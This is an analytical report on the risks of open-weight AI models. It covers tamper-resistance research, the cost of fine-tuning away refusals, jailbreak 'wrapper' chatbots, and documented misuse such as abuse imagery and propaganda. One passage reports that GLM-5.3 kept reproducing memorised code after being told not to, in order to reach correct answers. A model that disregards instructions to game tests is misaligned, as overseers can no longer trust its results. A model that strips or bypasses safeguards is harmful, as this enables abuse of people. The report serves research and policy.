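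Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales, because Chinese developers can draw on their rivals' abilities instead of building everything themselves. Anthropic argues that the limits matter more, because distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips. Both claims could be true if distillation reduces the need for chips without removing it.

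Some Americans want stronger penalties. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) supports a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and wants the companies involved added to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The government had not listed them over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. Penalties might discourage future distillation campaigns, but they can't remove abilities from student models whose weights are already public, such as GLM-5.3.

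## Attempts to make released models hard to modify

Because a developer can't withdraw published weights, any protection against modification must be built in before release. Tamper resistance is how well a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights. Researchers have tried to improve it mainly by training the model against simulated attacks so that its safeguards persist, or by leaving dangerous knowledge out of its pre-training data.

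### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

Suppose a hotel's assistant has learned the code for the staff door from its training data, and the hotel has trained it not to give the code to guests. Someone with the weights could undo that training by fine-tuning the assistant on a few examples of it answering questions it used to refuse. The examples don't need to contain the code, because the model has already learned it.

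If the code had never been in the training data, the same examples would make the assistant willing to answer, but it would give a wrong code. The attacker would have to find the right code elsewhere and add it through training or a prompt, but an attacker who had already found the code wouldn't need the assistant.

A person can have all the relevant scientific papers and still not understand them. A model trained on those papers could explain and combine them, so an attacker may find it worthwhile to restore scientific knowledge that a model lacks. This takes far more data than removing refusals. In 2023, ten examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer harmful requests, while attacks on models that lack the knowledge have used hundreds of millions of tokens.

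### Training against a simulated attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and has two objectives, one nested inside the other.

The inner objective is the attacker's. The training program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps on material that the safeguard should block. The outer objective is the defender's. The program measures how well the safeguard survived in the attacked copy, then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack achieves less. It also penalises any loss of ordinary ability, since a model made of random numbers would resist every attack and be useless. In simplified form, the program looks for the weights, θ, that make this sum as small as possible:

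a × (average failure of the safeguard after an attack on θ) + b × (loss of ordinary ability in θ)

The numbers a and b set the balance between the two aims. Calculating exactly how a change in the original weights would affect the model 64 steps later is impractical, so the program uses the gradient from the attacked copy as an approximation.

The results depend heavily on how the program measures failure. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to keep the attacker's loss high, the model blocked the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token worked better.

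TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. The unprotected model answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. Across up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, typically 500 steps long, versions with four other defences averaged between 61% and 66% after the attack, while the TAR version averaged 35.2%. But TAR had already lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack.

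TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training.

SEAM, a 2025 successor, tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. It arranges the weights so that the gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposing directions. A training step that makes the model better at harmful answers therefore makes it worse at everything else, and the attacker ends up with a compliant but useless model. However, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) showed that simple, well-known attacks involving no fine-tuning could get past both TAR and SEAM, with success rates as high as 96%.

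*A Few Steps Further* (2026), which sorts fifteen defences into types and tests six, points to a more general problem. A defender must choose before release which attacks to simulate, but a real attacker can then train for longer or in a different way.

### Leaving knowledge out of pre-training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology that could help someone make a weapon out of the pre-training data in two stages. The first stage searched every document for terms on a list, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Documents with two or more of these terms went to the second stage, and the rest, about 92% of the total, stayed in the training data without further review. In the second stage, a small classifier separated documents about the dangerous subject from those that only shared some of its vocabulary. The filtering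 used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every pre-training document that the list had flagged, 8.4% of the total. This made no noticeable difference to the models' abilities in other subjects.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid one of the other defences. Filtering could therefore help an honest business adapt a model without accidentally making it dangerous.

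The main weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A defence added after pre-training could prevent this, but no combination of defences they tried withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

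O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model a search tool could also use the tool directly, so the model may not add much. Filtering might still make such a model less useful. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field. The same could be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test in large models.

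Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests, probably because neither depends on a small set of precise facts. Hacking is difficult to filter for a different reason, which is that attackers and defenders share so much knowledge. A developer could hardly remove everything that contributes to the hacking ability of a model like GLM-5.3 without also making it worse at programming.

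### Later tests of filtering

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested filtering in models that learn from protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting the properties of such proteins. Training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a bigger obstacle in much larger models. Most of the sequences are public, whereas an attacker might have more trouble finding the data for other subjects.

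Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenged the *Deep Ignorance* result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They fine-tuned the original filtered and unfiltered models on questions from the same biology test. The filtered model learned more slowly, as expected. But after they rewrote its weights in a way that took little compute and left its answers unchanged, fine-tuning brought it to 69.3% on the training questions, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. A similar rewriting of the unfiltered model's weights made it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

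Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent resistance depends on how the weights happen to represent the model, not on what knowledge the model lacks. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because they ran only 293 training updates, with three repeats, and the rewritten filtered model still scored 54% on questions outside the training set, compared with 60% for the unfiltered one. Even so, a developer can't assume that a model is hard to retrain just because it lacks certain knowledge.

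Filtering can also be combined with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the pre-training data, then used some of them for a single step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

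For a model with about 1 billion weights, filtering alone raised this number to 100,000 tokens, and filtering with suppression raised it to 2.09 million. The advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in this one. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pre-training data, and by the earlier rule of thumb for training costs, one GPU could process that many in about half a minute.

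### TamperBench: 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

Researchers often choose the attacks used to test their own defences, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), released in February and presented at the KDD data-mining conference in August, provides a common test. The researchers applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Two kinds used harmless training data, to imitate a business that weakens a model by accident. Six used harmful data in different forms, and the ninth disturbed the model's internal activity while it was running. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result.

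An automated grader scored each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1, with refusals near 0 and specific, convincing answers near 1. A model that scored 0.74 overall could have answered about 74% of the requests in full, or nearly all of them in less detail.

The researchers counted only modified models that had lost no more than 10% of their original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search for harmful replies can produce a model that complies with every request but can no longer help with difficult ones. In one unrestricted attack, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the test fell from 59% to 18%, far below the limit of about 53%.

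Even with the limit, every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. The models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before anyone modified it, so tampering does not account for all of this.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. TAR lowered the worst-case score the most, from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR version scored about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

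The main test covered only models with up to 8 billion weights, which are small by current standards. Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on two larger models.

| Model family and attack | Score at 8 billion weights | Score of the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, harmful fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Qwen3, a second form of harmful fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.88 (32 billion) |
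| Llama-3-Instruct, harmful fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.93 (70 billion) |

These results give no sign that size protects a model's refusals, although two models are too few to establish a trend. TamperBench also measures only whether refusals survive, so its results don't apply to filtering, which can leave a model willing to answer but without the knowledge to answer well.

### Claimed and independently tested resistance

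Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences on three models. None withstood the strongest attacks while preserving the model's abilities. The defences could do better against a weak attack that used at most 64 training steps and very little harmful data. One defence, tuned for that attack, cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might limit accidental damage, but a deliberate attacker would train for longer.

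Casper and colleagues also find that developers of defences across the field often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers test the defences, the best ones last only several hundred steps. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because a step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples. But outside testers also found serious side effects, and defences that lasted longer tended to make models less knowledgeable and less fluent.

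Few companies publish tests of this kind for the models they release. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for popular models from ten leading open-weight developers, as of October 2025. Six developers mentioned removing unsafe training data, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI, for its gpt-oss models, reported testing what a deliberately modified version could do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that the leading developers were testing their models thoroughly with the safeguards removed.

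Companies may run such tests without publishing them. They have little incentive to publish them because good defences are expensive to develop and a published test could make a popular model look dangerous. Without the results, outsiders know how the original model behaves but not what a modified version could do.

### Ten GPU-hours, 2,000 or 16,000

Supporters of these defences can reply that a defence only has to make modification expensive enough to put people off. Casper and colleagues accept that no such defence can do more than this, since enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. The table compares three levels of expense for a model like the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, assuming GPUs cost $2 an hour.

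| What the attacker has to do | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the filtered model on 305 million tokens | About 10 | $20 |
| Undo an imaginary defence 200 times as strong | 2,000 | $4,000 |
| Train the model again from the beginning | About 16,000 | $32,000 |

The first figure, $50, comes from Maiwald and colleagues, who assume a higher hourly price. Either amount is too small to stop anyone who knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a person who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. Retraining a larger model would cost more, but still only about $180 for one with 70 billion weights and the same number of tokens.

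A defence that took thousands of GPU-hours to undo would put off hobbyists, but none of these tests found one. Even a defence that cost $4,000 to undo might not be enough, because Anthropic spent slightly more than that on removing GLM-5.3's refusals.

At most, a defence can make its removal take as much computing power as fully retraining the model. Tamirisa and colleagues leave attackers with that much computing power out of their analysis because such attackers could train their own model without safeguards. If a defence reached this limit, releasing the weights would give an attacker little help with the protected subject. Existing defences fall far short of it. The fine-tuning attack on the filtered models used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as their pre-training.

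Good training data may be a more serious obstacle than computing. For their attack, O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research collection that had cost its creators more than $200,000, including the accompanying tests. They think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help to assemble something similar, and more for truly dangerous material. That would make filtering most useful where the missing information is hard to find. But if one well-funded group collected the data and published the retrained model, nobody else would have to pay for the data or the computing.

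## Recorded misuse of modified models

ThreatDown counted 75 new models with labels such as "uncensored" published on Hugging Face in July 2025, and 822 in April 2026. These counts show that modified models exist, but many reports lack evidence that anyone used such a model for a harmful purpose, or that its output then hurt someone or helped an attack succeed. A person can download a model and never run it, or use it to write a fraudulent email that nobody answers.

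| Type of misuse | A modified model exists | Someone used it | It contributed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse images of children | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual images of identifiable adults | Yes | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |
| Hacking | Yes | Little public evidence | No clear case |
| Russian propaganda websites | Yes | Likely | Unclear |
| Fraud | Yes | Weak evidence | No clear case |
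| Chinese military research | Yes | In its makers' tests | No public evidence |
| Biological or chemical attacks | Yes, models without refusals | No public evidence | No public evidence |

### Abuse images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds sexual abuse images of children online and works to remove them. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025.

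Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives later IWF figures for images alone. The IWF counted 4,512 in all of 2025 and 6,310 in the first half of 2026, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high in the second period. Some of the increase could come from more reports or better searching, because the IWF can count only what its analysts see.

These totals don't separate images by the model that made them. The link to modified models comes from analysts' observations of offenders' forums. In December 2025 they examined one dark web forum and found 202 custom models, some of which imitated identified victims of abuse. According to IWF, open-source models remain "the tool of choice" for these offenders, and some forums ban members who use hosted services, for fear that a company could trace them.

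The charity has also documented free add-ons that offenders trained on abuse images of a woman it calls Olivia, who is now in her 20s. Telling which add-on produced a particular image usually takes some inference, but an add-on like this has no innocent purpose. Survivors describe new images of themselves as a continuation of the abuse, so the harm doesn't depend on what a viewer does next.

CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) says that a British reporting service received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed someone had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These reports are good evidence of harm but weaker evidence of its cause, because some of the images may have come from a commercial app or ordinary photo editing.

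### Add-ons that imitate real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched a large model-sharing site and found 34,439 models that their uploaders had tagged as imitating celebrities. These had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, and four in five were small files produced by low-rank adaptation. They also labelled 15,349 image models on that site and Hugging Face by hand and found that about 2,080 imitated a real person. About 96% of these imitated women.

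The study relied on the models' names, tags and descriptions and generated no images, so it can't show what people did with the downloads. It is also hard to tell how many of the models were meant for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but the site prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags.

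Under pressure from payment processors, the site later banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in 2025 that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described a Hugging Face user who offered more than a dozen add-ons for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and one of America's top judges. The filenames paired the add-ons with a model that people mainly use for pornography, so their purpose is fairly clear. Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without consent, and the company had removed some similar tools after earlier investigations.

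Transformer also found an add-on for making fake nudes of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. She spoke in 2024 about how seeing such images of herself affected her, but the investigation doesn't connect those images to this add-on.

Use is easier to observe in the public demonstrations on Hugging Face, where people send requests to a model running on a server. *Unmoderated by Design*, a 2026 audit by AI Forensics, found that 73% of the monitored requests were sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or sexualise a person, or about 61% of all monitored requests. Only 3% of the audited demonstrations showed any sign of checking their output. The request figures don't show what the models produced, and some of the demonstrations may run unmodified models.

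### 24,105 items in 41 days

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a section of an anonymous forum where people post photographs and ask others to turn them into sexual images. They collected 80,366 posts over 41 days from January 27, 2026, and used several classifiers to identify 15,902 AI-generated or AI-altered sexual images of real people. They also counted all 8,203 videos because over 98% of a sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content.

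Celebrities appeared in only 44% of the 24,105 items. Many of the other targets may have been people the requesters knew, who might never find out that the images exist.

Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector that estimates which model was used from the image itself. It attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to one family of open-weight video models. The detector can't determine whether someone had modified the model, but other evidence suggests that modification was common. Forum users shared links to 4,216 fine-tuned models, and publishers described 1,451 of them as sexual. The developer of the main video model also says it filtered inappropriate material out of the training data. If the filter worked, somebody must have trained the model further before it could produce explicit videos.

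Deleting the models has had limited success. Most of the sexual models reached the forum through a single archive. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the models in that archive at least once, but people could still download them. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that companies' choices predictably shape patterns of misuse, and the heavy use of one family of open-weight video models fits that argument.

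### What criminal chatbots are built on

In 2023, a Portuguese programmer began selling WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. WormGPT used GPT-J, an open-weight model, according to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*. GPT-J was trained only to predict text, so it had no trained refusals to remove. The original service shut down, but other sellers reused the name.

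Researchers at the security company Cato Networks later traced two of these newer versions to existing models. One passed its users' messages to Grok, xAI's hosted model, and the other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Rapid7's *AI Goes on Offense* describes both as "wrappers", programs that send a user's message to an existing model along with instructions meant to get around its safeguards. Subscriptions started at about €60.

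A wrapper around Grok is misuse of a hosted model. The version built on Mixtral used an open-weight model, but a seller can run such a model without retraining it. CyberScoop's *Uncensored AI tool traced to Mistral, xAI Grok* says that criminal chatbots are usually "cobbled together" from open-source models and other tools. An advertisement for an "uncensored" chatbot is therefore poor evidence that anyone has modified a model, and a sale doesn't show that the buyer carried out an attack.

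Investigators have identified an open-weight model in at least one real attack, but the model was unmodified. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, a Chinese open-weight model running on Hugging Face's servers, and executed the replies as commands on infected computers. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military hacking group APT28. The model probably added little, because the commands collected files and system information and the attackers could easily have written them in advance.

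A month later, the security company ESET reported what looked like the first AI-powered ransomware, which used one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. The program turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, and ESET had found no victims.

### Propaganda written with Llama

The best-documented political case is CopyCop, a covert Russian network that created more than 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025. Many of them pose as local news outlets. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the network likely uses its own servers to run versions of Meta's Llama 3 that do not refuse requests.

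Several clues support this. Articles on the sites contained stray text from a language model, including a statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely operates the sites, mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama at a public event. A script Dougan showed on French television used software for running models on a user's own computer. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have reported that Russian military intelligence paid for Dougan's AI servers.

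Together these clues strongly suggest that the network runs its own model, but the exact version is less certain. Recorded Future named two candidates, largely because they were the most popular models that fitted Dougan's description. It gives the original model's knowledge cutoff as March 2023, two months later than the date in the article, although models are often wrong about their own cutoffs.

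The network's stories regularly spread across several social media platforms, but it is hard to say how much Llama contributed. The stories that spread were typically fake interviews, deepfakes and forged documents, probably prepared by people at a Moscow research centre. Llama mostly rewrote ordinary news to fill the sites and make them look real. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own stories or attracted mentions on social media. Llama probably made the operation cheaper and larger without supplying its most effective material.

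Recorded Future suggests that removing the refusals may also have made the model worse at following instructions, which would help explain the stray text that exposed the network.

### Military research, fraud and weapons

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama to create ChatBIT, a tool for answering questions on military subjects. In their paper, the researchers reported good results in their own tests but didn't say whether the army had put ChatBIT into service.

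Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the work was unauthorised, but it couldn't withdraw the weights. Within days, Meta announced it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. Whether military adaptation counts as misuse therefore depends partly on which country's military does it.

The evidence on fraud and terrorism is much thinner. An article reposted by Puresource News describes someone on a cybercrime forum who wanted to use AI for scam calls and got a recommendation for a tool that removes refusals. It also cites a Counter Extremism Project report about a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. The recommendation doesn't show that anyone made the calls, and the person in the chat room may have been boasting.

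No public report appears to tie a biological or chemical incident to a modified model. Such attacks are rare with or without AI, so a few years without a known case is weak evidence that the danger is low. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, published in July 2026, reports that open-weight models had almost no guardrails after people removed their refusals, but this finding comes from a benchmark rather than an attack.

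### Misuse of hosted models

People also do serious harm with unmodified hosted models. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok to generate 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is more than 270,000 a day, compared with about 590 items a day on the forum they studied. The first figure estimates all the sexualised images Grok produced, while the second counts only what people posted on one forum. "Sexualised" may also include milder images. Even so, a hosted service with weak safeguards can clearly produce abusive images in very large numbers.

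The most damaging documented cases of AI-assisted cybercrime involve hosted models. Dark Reading's *Cyberattack on Mexico's Government Agencies Highlight AI Threat* describes a small group that jailbroke Claude and ChatGPT and used them to break into at least nine government agencies. The attackers stole more than 195 million identity and tax records. No known attack using an open-weight model has done nearly as much damage.

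Hackers have good reasons to prefer hosted models, which are usually more capable and need no expensive hardware. The offenders on the forums that the IWF monitors care more about secrecy than about having the newest model.

### Why local misuse is harder to see

A company that hosts a model can publish evidence of misuse from its logs. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. The developer receives no logs from a model running on a criminal's own computer, so nobody can write an equivalent report about it. Investigators have to wait until someone posts the output, makes a mistake or boasts, or until police seize the machine.

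Some crimes committed with modified models are harder to trace than others. People post sexual images where researchers can count them, and detection software can often identify the likely family of models that made them. A phishing email or a piece of malware usually carries no sign of the model that helped write it. Sexual images may therefore be better documented than hacking partly because investigators can see more of them. The record on images still has large gaps, since offenders also share models and pictures over encrypted networks that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) can't monitor.

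Sometimes even the victim of an attack can't identify the model used. CyberScoop reported that after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company didn't know whether the AI agent responsible ran on "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". It found out only when OpenAI confirmed its own involvement through a security test. If the agent had run on a private copy of an open-weight model, no developer could have told Hugging Face which model it was.

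Suppose 1,000 criminals misuse hosted models and another 1,000 misuse modified ones. If investigators identify the model in 5% of the hosted cases and 0.5% of the modified ones, the public record will contain 50 hosted cases and five modified ones, even though both kinds of misuse are equally common.

The real detection rates are unknown, and providers miss cases too. The attack on the Mexican agencies became known because the company Gambit Security found the attackers' chat transcripts unprotected online. Providers also choose which cases to publish, and they may be less willing to describe attacks that their safeguards failed to stop.

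## Whether the misuse risk matches the developer's own

The public record can't show whether people who modify models are as dangerous as developers, because much of what they do on private machines never becomes known. But there is evidence about each of the four premises behind the claim that the risks are comparable: that people who modify a model gain similar control over its behaviour, that the model is nearly as capable as the developer's best, that these people face less oversight than a developer, and that there are more of them, including some with worse intentions.

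Control and capability determine how much harm someone could do with a model. Oversight, the number of people with access, and their intentions affect how likely that harm is.

### One weight holder or 100,000

"Comparable" could mean that a typical person with a modified model is as dangerous as the developer, or that all such people together are. The two meanings can give opposite answers. A rough formula shows why:

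expected harm in a year = chance of a serious attempt × chance that it succeeds × harm if it succeeds

The numbers below are invented, with harm in arbitrary units.

| | Developer | One weight holder | 100,000 weight holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious attempt | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 each |
| Chance of success | 50% | 1% | 1% each |
| Harm if it succeeds | 1,000 | 100 | 100 each |
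| Expected harm | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 10 |

In this example, one weight holder poses 1/500 of the developer's risk, but all the holders together pose 200 times the developer's risk. This comparison depends heavily on how trustworthy the developer is. If the developer's chance of attempting serious misuse were 2% a year instead of 0.01%, its expected harm would equal the group's.

Adding up the risk from each weight holder is also accurate only if their attacks don't overlap. Ten criminals who exploit the same software flaw probably do less harm than ten who exploit different ones, since one fix stops all ten. And an average doesn't distinguish many small crimes from one irreversible disaster.

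### Control over behaviour

For crimes that need only an obedient model, someone who has the weights has nearly as much control as the developer. Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400, and anyone can download a version that somebody else has already modified.

Hacking may not require altering the model. In October 2026, the AI security research firm Irregular tested the official version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, and the model refused none of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In Anthropic's tests, the same model had refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. The difference probably comes from the tasks, because an attack on a simulated network can look like legitimate security work. If so, holding the weights mainly frees a hacker from filters, logs and account bans.

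Weight holders also inherit behaviour they may not want. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after Irregular told it not to, and used the code to reach correct answers. A criminal who gives such a model a long task can't be sure it will follow instructions, but neither can its developer, Z.ai, so this weakness affects both in much the same way.

The developer of a popular hosted model can change what it tells all of its users, which no weight holder can do. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million questions a day and its developer slants one answer in 10,000 towards a political candidate. People who trust the product would then get 10,000 slanted answers a day. A weight holder can train a model to slant its answers in the same way but must then find an audience, as the CopyCop network did by building hundreds of websites.

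Because providers can still supervise their fine-tuning customers, the case for equivalence is mostly about people who hold the weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can try to build a dangerous version of its own model to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the method, called "malicious fine-tuning". The researchers trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they had it write code and use tools to solve capture-the-flag challenges, where the aim is to break into a deliberately vulnerable system.

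The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year. In both fields, OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. gpt-oss may have slightly exceeded other open-weight models in biological ability, but it was not a substantial advance. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

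Testing a modified model is better than asking an unmodified one harmful questions, because the modified version is the one an attacker would want. The result is a reasonable upper limit on the misuse risk if the testers try harder than any attacker will. In 2025, OpenAI's staff had more skill and computing power than nearly anyone else who might have tried to modify the model this way.

But that ceiling applied to the methods of August 2025, and people can now use better methods to modify the same weights. OpenAI also had an interest in the result because it wanted to release the models. The finding doesn't carry over to newer models either. In 2025, a modified open-weight model fell short of a closed model that OpenAI itself did not consider highly dangerous, but by late 2026, open-weight models could write working exploits for popular browsers.

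### Four months behind, or seven

Several organisations have since measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate for hacking in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

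CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on September 17 and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer lag for the same model, using an index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general ability instead and found a shorter lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

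The same Kimi model has since done well at hacking. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
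| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months |

The two figures for GLM-5.3 come from different tests, so they don't contradict each other. The estimates also leave out some of what a determined user could add. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested in July, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. On the other hand, its simulated networks had no active defenders.

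Open-weight models have repeated the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, though AISI cautioned in July that they might not. Within weeks of that caution, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched the newer Mythos 5.

### What a few months can hide

A lag measured in months is a poor guide to the size of the gap when abilities are rising quickly. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The tests weren't identical, but 23% and 90% are far enough apart to suggest a real difference in ability.

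GLM-5.3's score for finding flaws may also overstate how well it finds undiscovered ones. The firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that the firm examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Knowing the original program makes it easier to spot what someone has changed, and real attackers usually don't have that advantage with an undiscovered flaw. But GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown browser flaws for Anthropic, so memory can't fully explain its ability.

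All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. A developer also has models it hasn't released, so the lag behind its best model is longer than the table suggests, by an amount outsiders can't measure. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview shows how useful a head start can be. Fasano and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's count, the trusted defenders who received the model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A developer with worse intentions could have kept such a list for itself.

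The gap between a weight holder and a developer is much smaller if that developer published the weights. On the day Z.ai released GLM-5.3, anyone with enough hardware could run the same model that Z.ai was offering its customers. Someone with the weights can therefore be almost level with the developer that released them while being months behind another developer.

### What a weight holder still lacks

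A weight holder can change a model for a few thousand dollars, but that isn't enough to pre-train its successor. Those who can't pre-train have to wait for somebody else to publish a better model, while the developer can build one.

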